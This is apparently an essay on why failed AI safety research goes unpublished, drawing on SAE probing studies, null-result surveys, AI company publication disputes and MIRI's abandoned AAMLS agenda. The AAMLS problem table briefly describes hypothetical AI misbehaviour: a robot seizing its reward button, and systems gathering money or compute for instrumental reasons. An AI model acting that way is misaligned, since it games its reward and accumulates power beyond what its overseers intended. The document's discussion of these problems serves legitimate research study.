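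In machine learning, a team can change a setting and rerun an experiment the same afternoon. This makes it easier to find real faults, but also easier to get a lucky success. Suppose a team with an unsound agenda gives every failed project two more tries, and every try, including the first, has a 20 percent chance of success. The team will report success in about 49 percent of its projects, which is roughly what a sound agenda would achieve with one try per project. If the team remembers only how each project ended, its agenda will look as good as the sound one.

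A team's aim may also affect how readily it revises its beliefs. In an experiment by Masnick, Klahr and Knowles, people asked to produce an effect revised their beliefs less than people asked to find out what caused it. The participants were not working scientists, but much safety research also aims to produce an effect, since the team is trying to make a method work.

Expected results get less attention than unexpected ones. Fugelsang and colleagues observed that when a result matched the prediction, scientists typically just moved on to the next planned experiment. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar counted 23 exchanges about 22 expected findings and 176 about 18 unexpected ones at four meetings of one laboratory, or roughly one per expected finding and ten per unexpected one. Dunbar found this encouraging, because psychologists had accused scientists of ignoring evidence against their hypotheses,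 whereas these scientists concentrated on it and made little attempt to explain it away. But the same counts imply that an error that happened to produce the expected answer would have met very little questioning.

In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) examined 49 papers on predicting software defects and found demonstrable arithmetical or statistical errors in 22. A team therefore has good reason to suspect its own work when an experiment fails, and much the same reason when one succeeds, because the researchers behind those 22 papers had thought their results were ready to publish.

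Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that favourable results can go years without a hard test. Researchers had been reporting good scores on measures such as probing and reconstruction for more than two years before *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose components stay at or near random values instead of being fully trained. On a probing test using five features at a time, the partly random versions scored only 3 to 8 percent worse. One variant reconstructed the model's activations about as well as a fully trained SAE of an older design. The earlier scores may still reflect something real, but they are weaker evidence of learned features than they seemed.

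If a team never writes down a failure, the only record of it is in people's memories. For *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) spent two years observing two materials-science laboratories at an American university. Researchers very often failed to produce usable data, and they mostly dealt with these problems alone, although those who shared tasks with colleagues solved them more effectively. Researchers tended to blame themselves before questioning a published technique or a collaborator's materials. They often never found the exact cause, and sometimes they just moved on. Woo and Walsh could not tell whether people kept quiet because the problems seemed too specific to share or because they feared looking incompetent.

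These were mostly failures to get an experiment working, which in machine learning would be more like a crashed or unstable training run than a disappointing score. Scientists forget more interesting things too. Dunbar found that they often couldn't recall the steps by which an idea had developed, and that recordings of their meetings were more complete than their notebooks or papers. Staff also leave. If the researcher who ran two of the seven failed projects in the worked example takes another job, and the remaining colleagues forget both projects, their estimate will rise from 37 percent to 60 percent without any new evidence.

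Even a team that remembers every failure may never add them up. Each researcher knows why their own project stalled, and a manager may hear about the projects months apart. A paper covers one piece of work, and a plan for next year focuses on what the team wants to do. Neither normally requires a list of everything the team has tried within the agenda, so the team may never ask whether seven failures in ten is too many. Some recent tools do keep such a list for a single project. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI research assistant records all its experiments in one running report. Someone would still have to combine the reports from different projects.

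No study appears to measure any of this inside AI safety teams. The counts come from biology and materials science, and applying them to safety research is an inference from similar working conditions.

### A team that was misled and found out

The team behind one safety project left an unusually good record of changing its mind. The project began as a two-week research sprint in MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, supervised by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, asked whether SAEs could improve on ordinary linear probes. It was reasonable to think they might, because an ordinary probe weighs thousands of numbers and can fit coincidences in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less prone to this error, especially when examples are scarce or badly labelled.

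Subhash and Josh's first post was originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Across more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 27 percent of the time, and 35 percent of the time when there were fewer than 34 training examples. When 30 percent of the labels were deliberately wrong, SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40 percent of datasets, and with more wrong labels they did so on over 60 percent. Subhash and Josh concluded that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

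The post also shows uneven checking on a small scale. SAE probes showed no advantage when one class was much rarer than the other, and Subhash and Josh suggested that using only 34 training examples had confused the issue and proposed trying again with 1,024. For the favourable result on wrong labels, they disclosed in a footnote that they had done little to optimise the probes, but did not expect this to matter much because optimisation would help both kinds of probe. Both judgements were defensible and openly stated. Still, they responded to the disappointing result by planning a better experiment and to the encouraging one by planning applications.

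In the full paper, Kantamneni and colleagues expanded the collection to 113 datasets. Each required a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement followed logically from another. They also changed the test, because a method that wins 27 percent of the time is of little use to someone who can't tell in advance when it will win. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods on a *validation set* (data held back for choosing between methods) and uses whichever scores best. They measured how well the chosen method did on fresh test data, then repeated the exercise with SAE probes added to the five. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test.

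Researchers have to choose a method from each collection before they see the test scores. If the researchers had instead taken the best test score from each collection, adding SAE probes could never have lowered the result, since the highest of six scores is at least as high as the highest of the first five. Even a useless method would have seemed to help whenever it scored highest by chance.

With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit from SAE probes in this setting, because SAEs discard some of the information in the activations. They then tried four conditions in which ordinary probes should perform poorly. In the conditions with altered labels or test data, the validation set was no longer a reliable way to choose between probes,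 so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard kind of linear probe.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Five methods, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent of examples positive | Five methods, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
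| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Direct, against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | Translated or otherwise altered text, 8 datasets | Direct, against logistic regression | Often worse |

The researchers traced one of the failures on shifted data to its source. A feature that was active on mentions of living rooms identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They then gave the SAE the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The SAEs were trained mainly on English text, as the earlier post had noted. The training data was therefore at least partly the cause, which makes this failure weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

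The clearest example of a misleading success came when Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. The Anthropic team had used a single dataset and had taken information from the whole text. In the main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, the probes read the activations only at the last token (roughly, the last word or piece of a word), and SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues then let the SAE probes use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, a step called pooling, the win rate rose to 19.6 percent.

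The baseline still used only the last token, however, so the SAE probes had more information. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learned which tokens to attend to and combined information across them. They also chose between the pooled and last-token versions for both methods, and the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7 percent. More than half of the apparent success had come from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used only the last token. These rates are based on few datasets. The paper gives 60 for the comparison, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, which would make the drop a difference of five datasets.

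Subhash and Josh wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this happened repeatedly during the project. They were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which they had really wanted to win, until a search for a strong baseline made the improvements disappear. Some of the wins on noisy datasets had come from looking at test scores, and vanished once they had to choose a method by validation score. They had also believed that only SAE probes could expose accidental patterns in a dataset, such as AI-written texts ending in a full stop more often than human ones. Nanda suggested checking this by running an ordinary probe over a large body of other text, and to their surprise it revealed the same pattern.

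SAEs kept some advantages. Existing software made the accidental patterns much easier to find with an SAE. In a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, one SAE feature also classified the mislabelled sentences better than the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and Engels still put a correction at the top of their first post, saying that SAE probes were "not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

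In this case, capable researchers who had run every experiment themselves believed several favourable results that later shrank or vanished. They corrected themselves within months and published the correction, so the case doesn't show a team keeping a weak agenda alive. If the work had ended with the two-week sprint, they and their readers would probably have gone on believing the first post. It is unknown how often safety projects stop at that stage. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which gives the negative result some support, although the two groups shared members.

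### When a team is right to persist

The attribution problem also applies to this negative result. A reader of the second post argued that even a perfect SAE might do badly on the test, because the main experiments took activations from the same layer of the model for every dataset. If the model doesn't represent a concept cleanly at that layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals, but an SAE probe limited to a few features can't. Someone who replied accepted this in principle but doubted that it would make much difference. The objection would apply to many of the 113 datasets at once, like the shared code in the example above, so they are not 113 independent failures. But Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their core results on a second model with differently designed SAEs, which makes a fault in one set of SAEs a less likely explanation.

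Later work has narrowed the possible explanations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data whose true features are known, which rules out ambiguous labels and ill-chosen concepts. Ordinary probes scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the correct answers, but the gap still suggests a limitation of current SAEs rather than noise in the earlier tests. A better SAE might close it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat older SAEs on one standard benchmark but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets.

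Continued work on SAEs has produced better results in other uses. *Steering LLMs?* tested them for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. With a better procedure for choosing and labelling features, SAEs came close to a reference method that retrains a small part of the model, so poor feature selection was at least partly to blame for the earlier weak results. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the answer, reports that SAE probes outperformed other methods when trained on synthetic data and applied to real data. It suggests that tests like those of Kantamneni and colleagues may underestimate SAEs because they use well-labelled data with little shift, although Kantamneni and colleagues did include wrong labels and shifted data.

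Researchers also have a respectable tradition of protecting young ideas. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite an argument that the physicist Michael Faraday benefited from a strategy of "confirm early, disconfirm late", looking for support while an idea was new and trying hard to refute it only later. Kantamneni and Engels themselves thought it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious form of SAEs, as long as nobody took this as evidence that current SAEs worked well. The strategy requires a later attempt at refutation, which a team can postpone indefinitely if it keeps finding new faults to fix.

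A team may also know more than its critics. Woo and Walsh found that tracing a failure to its cause depended on detailed knowledge of the laboratory's materials, instruments and recent history, which an outside reviewer lacks. Suppose that broken code caused four of the seven failures in the worked example. The fair record is then three successes and three failures, which puts the chance that the agenda is sound at 79 percent. An outsider who counts all seven failures would arrive at 37 percent, which is far too low. If the code was fine, 37 percent is the right figure and the team is overrating its agenda.

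The team can often find out which is true by testing its explanation. If English training data explains why the living-room feature failed in French, an SAE trained on text in many languages should do better on the translated sentences. If that SAE also fails, the team can no longer blame the original result on English training data.

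## Why failed safety research is rarely written up

A team that has worked out why an experiment failed still has to decide whether to write it up. Writing takes time that could go to the next experiment, and it mostly helps other people avoid the same mistake. Some reasons for not publishing are respectable, but little of the evidence about them comes from AI safety. The best measurements cover economists and academic scientists, and most public information about AI companies' publication rules comes from the press.

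### What researchers expect reviewers to think

Most of the researchers who explained why they had abandoned null results from the TESS archive had assumed that nobody would publish them. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2022; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues tested whether experts think less of a study because its result was null. They invited 14,087 economists at 200 leading institutions to take an online survey, and 480 completed it.

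Each participant read four short descriptions of studies, loosely based on real papers, and estimated how likely a particular journal was to publish each one. One described a trial that gave $8,000 to randomly chosen disadvantaged students to see whether more of them would finish a degree. Some participants read that the money had raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others that it had raised it by 1.1. Both versions had 1,188 students and a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 2.9 points, so they measured the effect equally precisely. The plausible effects ran from about 1 to 12 points in the first version and from about −5 to 7 in the second, so only the first showed a clear effect.

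The economists thought that a null result cut a study's chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points, or about a quarter, which implies a drop from roughly 57 percent to 43. They also rated null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.33 lower for importance. Editors and PhD students penalized null results by similar amounts, although only about 35 participants were editors. In a second experiment, PhD students and other early-career researchers seem to have taken a null result as a sign of poor measurement, because they rated null estimates 1.27 standard deviations less precise when the true precision was the same.

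When a description included an expert forecast of a large effect, the penalty for a null result grew by another 6.3 points. This is a problem for popular research agendas, because a failure is most informative when people expected a success, and the economists thought such failures would be the hardest to publish. Nissen and colleagues assumed the reverse in the more hopeful version of their model.

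Chopra and colleagues measured beliefs about journals, and those beliefs may be too pessimistic. But researchers decide whether to write a paper before any editor sees the result, so the belief alone can keep failures unpublished. Suppose a researcher would work up to ten weeks for a guaranteed publication. If a successful result has a 57 percent chance of acceptance, writing it up is worth up to 5.7 weeks. If a failed result has a 43 percent chance, writing it up is worth up to 4.3 weeks. When a paper takes five weeks to write, the researcher will write up the success and drop the failure. When it takes three, the researcher will write up both. A modest penalty therefore matters most when papers already take a long time to write.

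We can only guess how far this applies to machine-learning reviewers. The economists were judging tidy studies with a stated uncertainty, whereas Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out that many AI venues have no rules on sample size and many papers don't report it. A reviewer who can't see how precisely a team measured its failure has more reason to distrust the result, so the penalty could be larger. On the other hand, safety researchers can avoid reviewers by posting online. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams blame the shortage of negative results in AI on rejection, writing time, scarce citations and funders' preferences, but their support comes from work on science in general, not from measurements in AI.

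The preference for successes is partly reasonable. A method can fail in far more ways than it can work, so readers can learn what to do next from a success, while a typical failure only rules out one of many options. If a conference accepted every unsuccessful variation on a training method, it would publish too many papers for anyone to read. This is a fair argument for describing most failures in a paragraph instead of a paper, but not for omitting them.

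### Valuing null results without publishing them

*The state of null results* (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025) surveyed 11,069 researchers in 166 countries for the publisher Springer Nature. It found that 85 percent thought sharing null results was important. Among those who had obtained null results themselves, 68 percent had shared them in some way or tried to, often by email or at a conference, but only 30 percent had submitted a paper based mainly on null results to a journal.

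The 85 and 30 percent figures describe different groups, and the sample leans towards people who care about the subject. Springer Nature recruited participants through its own mailing lists, websites and social media. Almost half worked in medicine or biology, 4 percent worked in industry, and the list of subjects had no separate entry for computer science. The numbers also don't match, since the 53 percent of participants who recalled a project with mostly null results would be about 5,900 people, but the percentages for sharing use a base of 7,057.

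A larger problem is that the survey counted researchers rather than results. Someone who got ten null results and told a colleague about one of them counts as having shared. The proportion of null results that nobody outside the team hears about could therefore be much higher than the proportion of researchers who have never shared any.

Emery and colleagues also asked 1,489 people about obstacles to journal publication. These people had null results and thought sharing them was important, but had never tried to. Expected rejection was the most common concern, at 69 percent, while 52 percent didn't know which journal to try and 21 percent worried that their peers would think less of them.

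Authors who submitted null results had more success than these worries suggest. Of the 2,119 people who had submitted such a paper, 58 percent reported that a journal had accepted their latest one, though the survey had no comparable figure for positive results. Among those with an accepted paper, 20 percent said it had helped their career and 6 percent said it had harmed it, but these figures leave out people whose papers were not accepted. One participant in Denmark approached a dozen journals over two years and finally had to make the paper sound less negative.

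An American materials scientist described a less obvious problem with how research is rewarded. The scientist had published evidence that one line of work on removing sulphur from coal was continuing only because of false positive results, and work in the area then more or less stopped. Many people read the paper, but few cited it, because hardly anyone was still writing papers on the subject. It improved the scientist's reputation for careful work, but a researcher whose employer counts citations would have gained more from a less decisive result that left many people arguing about it.

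### Why a convincing failure costs more than a success

A team can show that a method works by finding one version that does, but to show convincingly that it fails, they have to try the versions a sceptical reader would suggest. Suppose a method has three settings with four reasonable values each, which makes 64 combinations. If eight of them work, a team that tries them in random order will find one after about seven attempts on average. If none work, the team needs all 64 attempts to be certain. They could stop after 20, since a method with eight working combinations would have a 4 percent chance of failing that many times in a row, but that is still nearly three times as many attempts as the average success takes.

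A team reporting that a method failed has to show that it used the method competently, for instance by running the same code on a problem where the method is already known to work. It also needs a strong baseline and enough data to rule out bad luck. Reports of success should meet the same standard, but most of the favourable papers that McGreivy and Hakim checked did not. Readers who want the method to work have less reason to look for faults in a paper that reports a success.

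The SAE probing project gives some idea of the extra work a negative result can take. The favourable first post came out of a two-week sprint, but Kantamneni and colleagues needed a full paper's worth of further tests to reverse it. Part of the difference is that papers take more work than posts. But much of the additional checking tested whether the experiment had been fair to the method, which researchers with a welcome result could have left unchecked.

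Some failed safety research may go unpublished because researchers don't want to write it up. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It lists staff not wanting to go through the process of writing a paper as one possible reason other safety work at these companies might stay unpublished, but does not estimate how often this happens. In the Springer Nature survey, 20 percent of the people who had never tried to share their null results thought it would take too much time, far fewer than the share who expected rejection. The two concerns are hard to separate, though, because five weeks of writing seems excessive mainly to someone who expects the paper to be rejected.

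A team that can't tell whether its idea or its code was at fault has good reason not to publish. A careless report of failure might persuade other people to abandon a sound method, and a careful one could take longer than the original project. A short note that admits the uncertainty would avoid the first problem with little effort, but it would persuade fewer people. Failed experiments are easier to repeat in machine learning than in most sciences. AI experiments seldom depend on recruiting human volunteers, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams observe, so a team working with small models can often repeat a failed run many times and report how consistent the failure was.

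### Grants, fellowships and renewals

A researcher on a short grant may need a successful project to get the grant renewed. Suppose there is time for three projects, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and writing up a failure takes as long as running another project. If the researcher never writes up failures, the chance of at least one success before the deadline is 88 percent. If the researcher plans to write up the first project if it fails, the chance drops to 75 percent, because the write-up would leave time for only one more project.

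In an unsound agenda, where each project has a 20 percent chance of success, the same decision lowers the researcher's chance of having at least one success to show from 49 percent to 36 percent. That is a loss of about a quarter, compared with a seventh in the sound agenda. On these assumptions, the pressure to move on is strongest in unsound agendas, where a public record of failure would be most useful.

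This mechanism is plausible for AI safety, where fellowships and early grants can be short, but there is little evidence for it, and that evidence comes from outside AI safety. One American physicist told Springer Nature that they lost a grant after publishing a paper showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. Only 21 percent of survey participants knew of any support from their funder for sharing null results. Those who knew of support from a funder or institution were more likely to have shared such results, perhaps because support helps, or because people look for support once they have decided to share.

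None of this shows that AI safety funders punish failure. Their application forms and reporting rules would be better evidence, especially if they required applicants to list past projects that failed. A funder might also learn of a failure from a private report and renew the grant anyway, without the public ever hearing of it. Fellowship projects can end in a published negative result, since the SAE probing work began in a training programme. But that project produced a substantial paper, which a fellow with an inconclusive result and two weeks left may not be able to write.

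Funders also have sensible reasons to reward visible success. They often can't judge the work in detail, and a researcher who has made something work has shown some skill. When a newcomer's first project fails, inexperience is a likely cause, and readers of a public account might learn more about the newcomer than about the idea. But a funder who rewards only success can't distinguish a careful researcher who tested a bad idea from a careless one who tested a good idea badly, because neither has a success to show when the grant comes up for renewal.

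### Company review and dangerous details

Researchers at an AI company may not have the final say over whether their work is published. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had introduced stricter vetting to protect its competitive position. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management sometimes delayed papers for up to six months and blocked others.

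Delaying or banning all sensitive papers would leave outsiders with less information, but it would not necessarily make an agenda look better than it is. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more worrying allegation from researchers, that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. That would be publication bias in the strict sense. The researchers said DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the company may have been avoiding controversy as well as protecting its image. All three articles retell the same Financial Times report, so they count as one source.

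Commercial secrecy might even hide more successes than failures. Delaney and colleagues point out that a safety technique that also makes a model more useful is valuable to competitors. Learning that a technique does nothing is worth less to them, although it could save them the trouble of trying it. Concern about reputation, however, gives companies a reason to hide failures, so it is unclear whether company review makes safety agendas look better or worse. DeepMind researchers published their own disappointing results on SAEs in 2025, so the company's review process does not block every negative result.

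The 2025 reports about OpenAI concern economics. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a Wired article about Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that they should discuss hard subjects, but that a company releasing AI also had to take responsibility for the outcomes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes an earlier complaint from Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. He said the company reviewed its publications from so many angles that he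 found it hard to write about everything he thought important.

In a more recent dispute, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and told reporters that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denies that the firings were about raising safety concerns. The three dispute its account and fear that the episode will discourage colleagues from speaking freely. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* also describes a pilot in which outside researchers assessed OpenAI's safety systems. The nonprofit METR, which took part, said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. An employee who had followed these disputes might hesitate to publish a failure that revealed anything about a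 model's design, although none of the disputes was about a failed experiment.

Some details are dangerous to publish. If a team explains how attackers got past a safeguard, other attackers can use the explanation. Delaney and colleagues note that publication can help people who want to misuse AI, and that some results may matter for national security. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's policy of keeping much of its research private came partly from concern about spreading ideas that speed up AI development.

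Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively safe to publish, but think that some work on making models resistant to attack is better kept private. Secrecy is therefore a weak explanation for unpublished failures in SAE research, but a stronger one for those in defences against attack. Even for defences, a company could usually say how many it had tried without describing them.

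### When time is short

Many AI safety researchers think that dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. Someone who believes this may prefer to start the next experiment instead of writing up a failed one. The case for doing this is strongest if the next experiment is much more promising and few other people are likely to repeat the failed one.

Whether writing up a failure saves time overall depends on how long the write-up takes. Suppose an attempt takes three months and a short note about its failure takes two weeks. The note saves more time than it takes, on average, if it has at least a one in six chance of stopping one other team from trying the same thing. To break even, a full paper that takes three months has to stop one team for certain, or have an even chance of stopping each of two. Urgency is therefore a better excuse for skipping the paper than for skipping the note.

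If an experienced researcher's month is worth four of a newcomer's, a note about a failed attempt needs a two in three chance of stopping a newcomer from repeating it to be worth writing. The newcomer might also learn something from the failure, as students do when they repeat old experiments. But the experienced researcher can't easily judge how many people are about to try the idea, because newcomers seldom announce projects before starting them.

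A short deadline also makes it worse to repeat a failed experiment. If only two years remain, three months is an eighth of the time available to the next team. A rough note this week may be worth more than a polished paper next year, because it can reach that team before it starts. During a six-month company review, two teams in succession could each spend three months on the same failed experiment. Urgency justifies complete silence only when the deadline is so close that nobody else could finish the experiment, since a warning would then save very little time.

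### Neglect and concealment

A result is neglected when nobody gets round to writing it up, for example because the researcher expects a rejection and starts another project. Concealment means withholding a result because of what it would reveal, as when a manager blocks a paper because it makes a product look bad. Leaving a result unpublished out of embarrassment falls somewhere between the two. In the Springer Nature survey, 16 percent of those who had never tried to share their null results were worried about feeling embarrassed or like a failure.

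The evidence suggests that null results in academic science go unpublished mainly through neglect rather than concealment. Only 9 percent of the same group said their institution or funder did not allow them to share null results, while most expected a rejection or did not know where to submit. That comparison probably understates concealment, because the question went only to people who thought sharing was important. It also relies on people being honest about their motives, and it is more comfortable to say that no journal would have taken a result than that publishing it would have hurt a grant application.

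The evidence from AI companies is weaker and less reassuring. Former employees say that companies have deliberately restricted publication, and OpenAI denies suppressing research. But none of the press reports identifies a failed safety method that a company stopped its staff from describing. It would be useful to compare how often companies and independent groups publicly report that a safety project failed. If such reports are just as rare from groups with no product to protect, neglect is probably enough to explain most of the unreported failures.

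## Two accounts of failure from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has no AI product to protect, and its researchers have publicly described two failures of their own. Both projects aimed at theoretical understanding. A theorist who spends a year on a problem without solving it has no score to report, unlike a team that tests a classifier and can see when it scores below a baseline. Theoretical work has failed when the researchers stop expecting progress, and outsiders find out only if the researchers tell them.

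### An agenda of eight problems

From 2014 MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In 2016 it added a second agenda, Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems (AAMLS), which assumed that powerful future AI would resemble the machine learning of the time. MIRI (2016) announced that Jessica Taylor was leading the new agenda and that it would take up about half of the institute's research effort.

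Taylor introduced its eight problems in a 2016 talk, which is available in written form as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

| Problem | What a solution would provide |
|---|---|
| Informed oversight | A way for people to judge the work of a more capable system, such as a story with well-hidden plagiarism |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier that asks for help when its training examples don't settle the answer |
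| Robust human imitation | A guarantee that a system trained to imitate people doesn't differ from them in ways too subtle to notice |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A sandwich-making robot that keeps making sandwiches instead of seizing the button that delivers its reward |
| Impact measures | A way to measure a plan's effects on the world, so that training can penalize large ones |
| Mild optimization | A system that stops looking for better plans once it has one that is good enough |
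| Averting instrumental incentives | A system that doesn't gather money or computing power just because they help with almost any goal |
| Conservative concepts | A system that rejects some good sandwiches rather than accept a toxic one |

Taylor's most concrete work was on inductive ambiguity identification. Suppose a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs is shown a wild cat. The training pictures don't settle whether a wild cat counts as a cat, so the classifier should ask a person. In an existing approach called "Knows What It Knows" learning, the system compares several models that fit the examples so far. If their estimates for a new picture differ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, it asks for a label. Otherwise it answers. It must never give an answer that is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and it should ask only rarely. Taylor explained that a system can meet both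 conditions with high probability if the possible models are few or mathematically simple. But the guarantee also requires one of the models to be exactly right, which is unrealistic.

Taylor tried a different assumption. Let $Q(f)$ be the probability that the system initially gives to a labelling rule $f$, and let $P(f)$ be the probability it ought to give. She assumed that for every rule,

$$Q(f) \geq \frac{1}{k}P(f).$$

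If $k$ is 100, for example, a rule whose probability should be 10 percent must be given at least 0.1 percent. The goal was a system that would classify almost as well as if it had started with $P$. Taylor told her audience that the work was incomplete but early results were "somewhat promising".

Within a year, Taylor had changed her mind. In a personal post, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), she wrote that her thinking on inductive ambiguity now seemed like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of this. She added that she and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better, but still too vaguely to solve them. The post has no clear date, but *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed it as new on 16 June.

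Taylor thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of the problems, which she had mostly chosen because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. Typically, an existing approach had a known flaw, and there was some vague reason to think a better one was possible, such as the fact that humans do something different. Researchers had made more progress on the agent foundations problems, where they had started with a strong intuition that a solution ought to exist. Such intuitions can be wrong, but Taylor argued that each has a definite model behind it, which research can test.

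The problems also had no clear standard for a solution. For the problem about the sandwich-making robot, Taylor wasn't sure a recognizable mathematical statement of the question existed. She strongly preferred theory to experiments, and she found these problems didn't suit purely theoretical work. Her post is therefore weaker evidence against an experimental approach to the eight problems.

Her last reason was that she kept finding other work more rewarding. She helped develop logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and later turned to philosophy and strategy. "Though I was officially lead on AAMLS, I mostly did other things," she wrote. She thought this was mostly the right choice, but that it made "the official story somewhat misleading".

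This admission makes the failure weaker evidence against the agenda. Half of a research institute working on eight problems for a year and solving none would be substantial evidence that the agenda was unpromising, but the test was much weaker if the leader spent most of that year on other things. In the worked example from earlier sections, ten failures would lower the chance that an agenda is sound from 50 percent to 1 percent, but two would lower it only to 28 percent. Outsiders usually underestimate how many attempts were made because failures go unreported, but here the official account would have led them to overestimate the number.

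MIRI had given outsiders some warning. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rated the institute's progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared the ratings with its predictions. MIRI classed most AAMLS work under two areas, error tolerance and value specification. It had predicted a 3 in both for 2016, but gave them a 1 and a 2. A careful reader could see that the work was going slowly, but not that its leader was spending most of their time on something else.

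The later official accounts were brief. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who had also worked on the agenda, had left. More than a year later, MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explained that MIRI had reduced its focus on AAMLS because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. Taylor's post is much more useful to someone choosing a research problem, because in it she identifies a likely dead end and criticizes how she chose her problems. At least one person used it this way, commenting that they were exploring their own agenda and that the post was food for thought.

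### A programme that MIRI kept private

By the time Taylor published her post, MIRI had begun exploring new research directions. It planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017, in case the results sped up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI could afford to experiment. MIRI (2017) reported a donation of about $1 million from a cryptocurrency investor and a three-year, $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker.

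In November 2018, the institute's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), outlined the new research in *2018 Update*. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network step by step to reduce its errors, and the resulting systems are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation for powerful AI that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. It also wanted to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into code. Its researchers wrote much of their software in the programming language Haskell. Soares gave no technical details about the work, but he was confident about its prospects and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

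He also announced that most of MIRI's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. (Some research, including much of the work on agent foundations, continued to appear in public.)

One reason for the policy was the risk of helping people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, while probability theory was central to the development of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and it couldn't withdraw an idea after publishing it.

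The other reasons had more to do with speed. Soares considered haste essential, although people at MIRI were uncertain and disagreed about how much time remained before AGI. He thought researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain themselves to a wide audience. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares also thought outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, since many readers of MIRI's earlier papers had misunderstood their purpose.

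Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, and researchers elsewhere would not benefit from its insights. He acknowledged that other people might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Still, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

These arguments mostly concern ideas that work. A failed method is less likely to help someone build a dangerous system, although a full description of it might reveal other ideas that could. But failures also take time to explain, and publishing one seldom offers the specific benefit needed to justify an exception. A default of nondisclosure therefore tends to keep failures private even when publishing them would be harmless.

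### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

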